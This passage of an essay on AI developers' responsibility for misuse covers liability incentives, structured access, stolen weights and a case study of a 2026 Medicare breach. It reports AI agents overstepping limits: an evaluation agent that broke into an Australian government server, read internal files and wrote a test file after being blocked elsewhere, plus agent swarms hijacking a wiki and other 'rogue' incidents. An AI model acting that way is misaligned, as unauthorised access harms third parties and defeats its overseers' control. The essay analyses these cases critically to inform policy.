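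The last reply, which does not depend on numbers, is that people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do. Bernard Williams, in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), imagined George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such research, but if he refuses, a keener chemist will take the job and work faster. Because of that special responsibility, Williams did not think it obvious that George should accept. A developer can likewise refuse to help a known extortionist, even if the extortionist will then use another model.

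Critics could answer that a company has no conscience to protect, and that it should not burden honest researchers just to avoid taking part in wrongdoing. This is a fair objection to blocking ambiguous requests, but a weak one when the request is clearly criminal, because refusing it does not burden honest users. The availability of open-weight models is therefore a good argument against burdensome restrictions on help that anyone can already get, but a poor one for serving known criminals. It also does not excuse the bad medical advice, since another chatbot's mistakes would not make this one safer.

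Even Zhuo and colleagues don't want unrestricted access. They propose that defenders build AI agents that can attack, but confine them to audited practice networks and use what they learn to train agents that can only defend.

### The incentive not to look

If knowing about a danger makes a developer responsible for it, the developer may prefer not to know. Ramakrishnan attributes part of this problem to market pressure, because discovering a danger can damage a company's reputation, but argues that lawsuits make it worse. If a company's test records show that it knew of a danger, a jury may award punitive damages on top of compensation. Strict liability would not solve this, since the company's knowledge could still increase the award.

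Developers can be easier to hold liable when they host a model than when they release its weights. Logs can show that an attacker used a particular hosted model, whereas the victim of an attack with an open-weight model often can't prove which model was involved. Ramakrishnan warns that this gives developers a reason to choose open weights, the riskier form of release. Negligence law partly counteracts this incentive, because a jury can find that the decision to publish the weights was careless.

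A legislature could reduce developers' financial incentive to stay ignorant of harm. Suppose a victim's losses are $10 million, and proof that the developer knew of the danger would add $30 million in punitive damages. A developer that never looks for the danger avoids the $30 million. If a statute added the same amount whenever a developer had failed to take reasonable steps to discover the harm, the developer would no longer save money by not looking. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages of this kind, as well as penalties for a developer that causes a catastrophe after omitting a precaution that a comparable company had taken.

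A developer should be blamed for misuse it would have known about if it had looked with reasonable care. If only actual knowledge counted, a company could use its own carelessness as an excuse. For this reason, Lepora and Goodin include what people should know as well as what they do know.

A company may know about a harm and not disclose it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed that a swarm of its agents had hijacked a German wiki only after Reuters broke the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to stay silent. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured them, which doesn't fully answer an accusation about executives. Later that month, OpenAI published its first reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

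### Concentrated power and surveillance

If developers are responsible for whatever they can control and see, they will tend to restrict and monitor their users more. Critics of structured access object that it lets a few companies decide who may use the most capable models when those companies also profit from selling them.

Shevlane replies that other people could make or supervise these decisions. Governments forbid shops to sell alcohol to children, and they could similarly set rules about which capabilities a developer may offer to whom. Independent civil society groups could also set standards. Or a central platform could host many developers' models and employ experts to decide on access. This would help small laboratories that can't afford their own controls, but it would give the platform itself a great deal of power.

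Shevlane also doubts that distributing a model widely distributes power. Someone who downloads a model can use it as they like but gains no say in how anyone else uses it. Wide distribution may mainly benefit people who already have power. Handcuffs, for example, mostly help the police, because the police have legal authority to arrest people. Likewise, an employee can't put the boss under AI surveillance. A developer that hosts its model, by contrast, could refuse to serve a government that wants to repress its opponents.

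That last point depends on developers refusing, but in Hussain's tests, ChatGPT gave usable guidance for most of the plain surveillance requests. The argument about freedom is also incomplete, because a user with their own copy of a model gains independence from its developer, even if not influence over other users. A newspaper that investigates AI companies might value that independence a lot.

Shevlane suggests that developers can monitor use while preserving privacy, but treats the details as an open problem. One model is the sniffer dog, which signals that a bag contains explosives without revealing what else is inside. This works for detecting known abuse images, but to tell a murder plan from a novel, someone has to read the text, and most of the text they read will belong to innocent people.

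Society could reasonably accept this for a few grave dangers but reject it for petty fraud. A developer's duty to look for misuse should therefore depend on how serious the harm is, as well as how easily the developer could find evidence of it.

### After the weights leave the developer's servers

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its control, but it is still responsible for the decision to publish and for what it could foresee then. If the tester had attacked the hospital with a downloaded model, any blame the developer bore would depend on whether it should have released a model with those abilities.

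After release, the developer should still warn people about flaws it discovers, offer a corrected version and stop distributing the old one. It has no duty to do what it cannot, such as recall every copy.

A developer whose weights are stolen did not choose to give up control. Before the theft, its duty is to protect the weights as carefully as the model's dangers require. Afterwards, it should promptly warn the authorities and likely targets, and perhaps give defenders access to its own copy, because it knows better than almost anyone what the thieves can do with the model. Hiding the theft to protect its share price would be a new wrong, even if its security had been excellent.

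The theft of a model would not by itself justify removing the safeguards on the hosted version, because many people who could misuse an app could not obtain or run a stolen model. If the thieves published the weights and others made them easy to use, the expensive safeguards would become harder to justify.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that the breach happened while OpenAI was evaluating the unreleased model the agent used. No customer was involved, and the AI Incident Database accordingly lists OpenAI as both developer and deployer.

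Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents a minister released to parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to the Medicare site and found that, without a password, it could make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface. It read parts of internal files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

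OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend", according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). A lack of intent rules out deliberate hacking but not carelessness. OpenAI chose the model, the task and the safeguards, so it could not blame a user's choice. It could also have foreseen that a capable agent with few restraints might go too far in looking for an answer. It could have limited the agent to approved websites, or had software alert an employee when the agent kept trying after a site blocked it.

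Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site, had left a weakness in its server that someone else might eventually have exploited. The agency therefore has reason to improve its security, but the weakness doesn't excuse OpenAI.

OpenAI is harder to excuse for what happened next, because its security team had documented the breach by 12 August but the company did not email Services Australia until 10 September. It sent the email to a public inbox for security tips, where nobody at the agency noticed it until the following afternoon. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told Altman of Australia's "extreme concern", according to *OpenAI breached Australian government site in June, PM Albanese reveals* (Zimmermann, 2026).

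Jason Kwon apologised on OpenAI's behalf at a parliamentary inquiry in October and accepted that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He promised that OpenAI would give immediate notice of future breaches and increase monitoring while it trains new models. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same inquiry that his company would have given notice within days, though it had found no such breach of its own. Ten days later, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents. It rated two of them "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

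OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach only because it reviewed billions of agent runs after its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a US technology company. Without that review, Australia might never have found out. A law that punished companies only for the breaches they discover would discourage such reviews. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting. A reporting deadline that started when a company discovered a breach would penalise delay like OpenAI's, but lawmakers would also have to require companies to look for breaches.

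Ramakrishnan argues that product liability cannot cover a model that escapes from a company's internal tests and causes harm outside the company, but negligence can.

Customers now give hosted agents similar tasks. If a health economist had asked a hosted agent to research Australian medical spending and it had broken into the same server, the economist would have done nothing wrong by asking. The developer would still have trained the agent and chosen its safeguards. The economist would share the blame only if they had loosened those safeguards, or had seen the agent attacking the server and let it continue.
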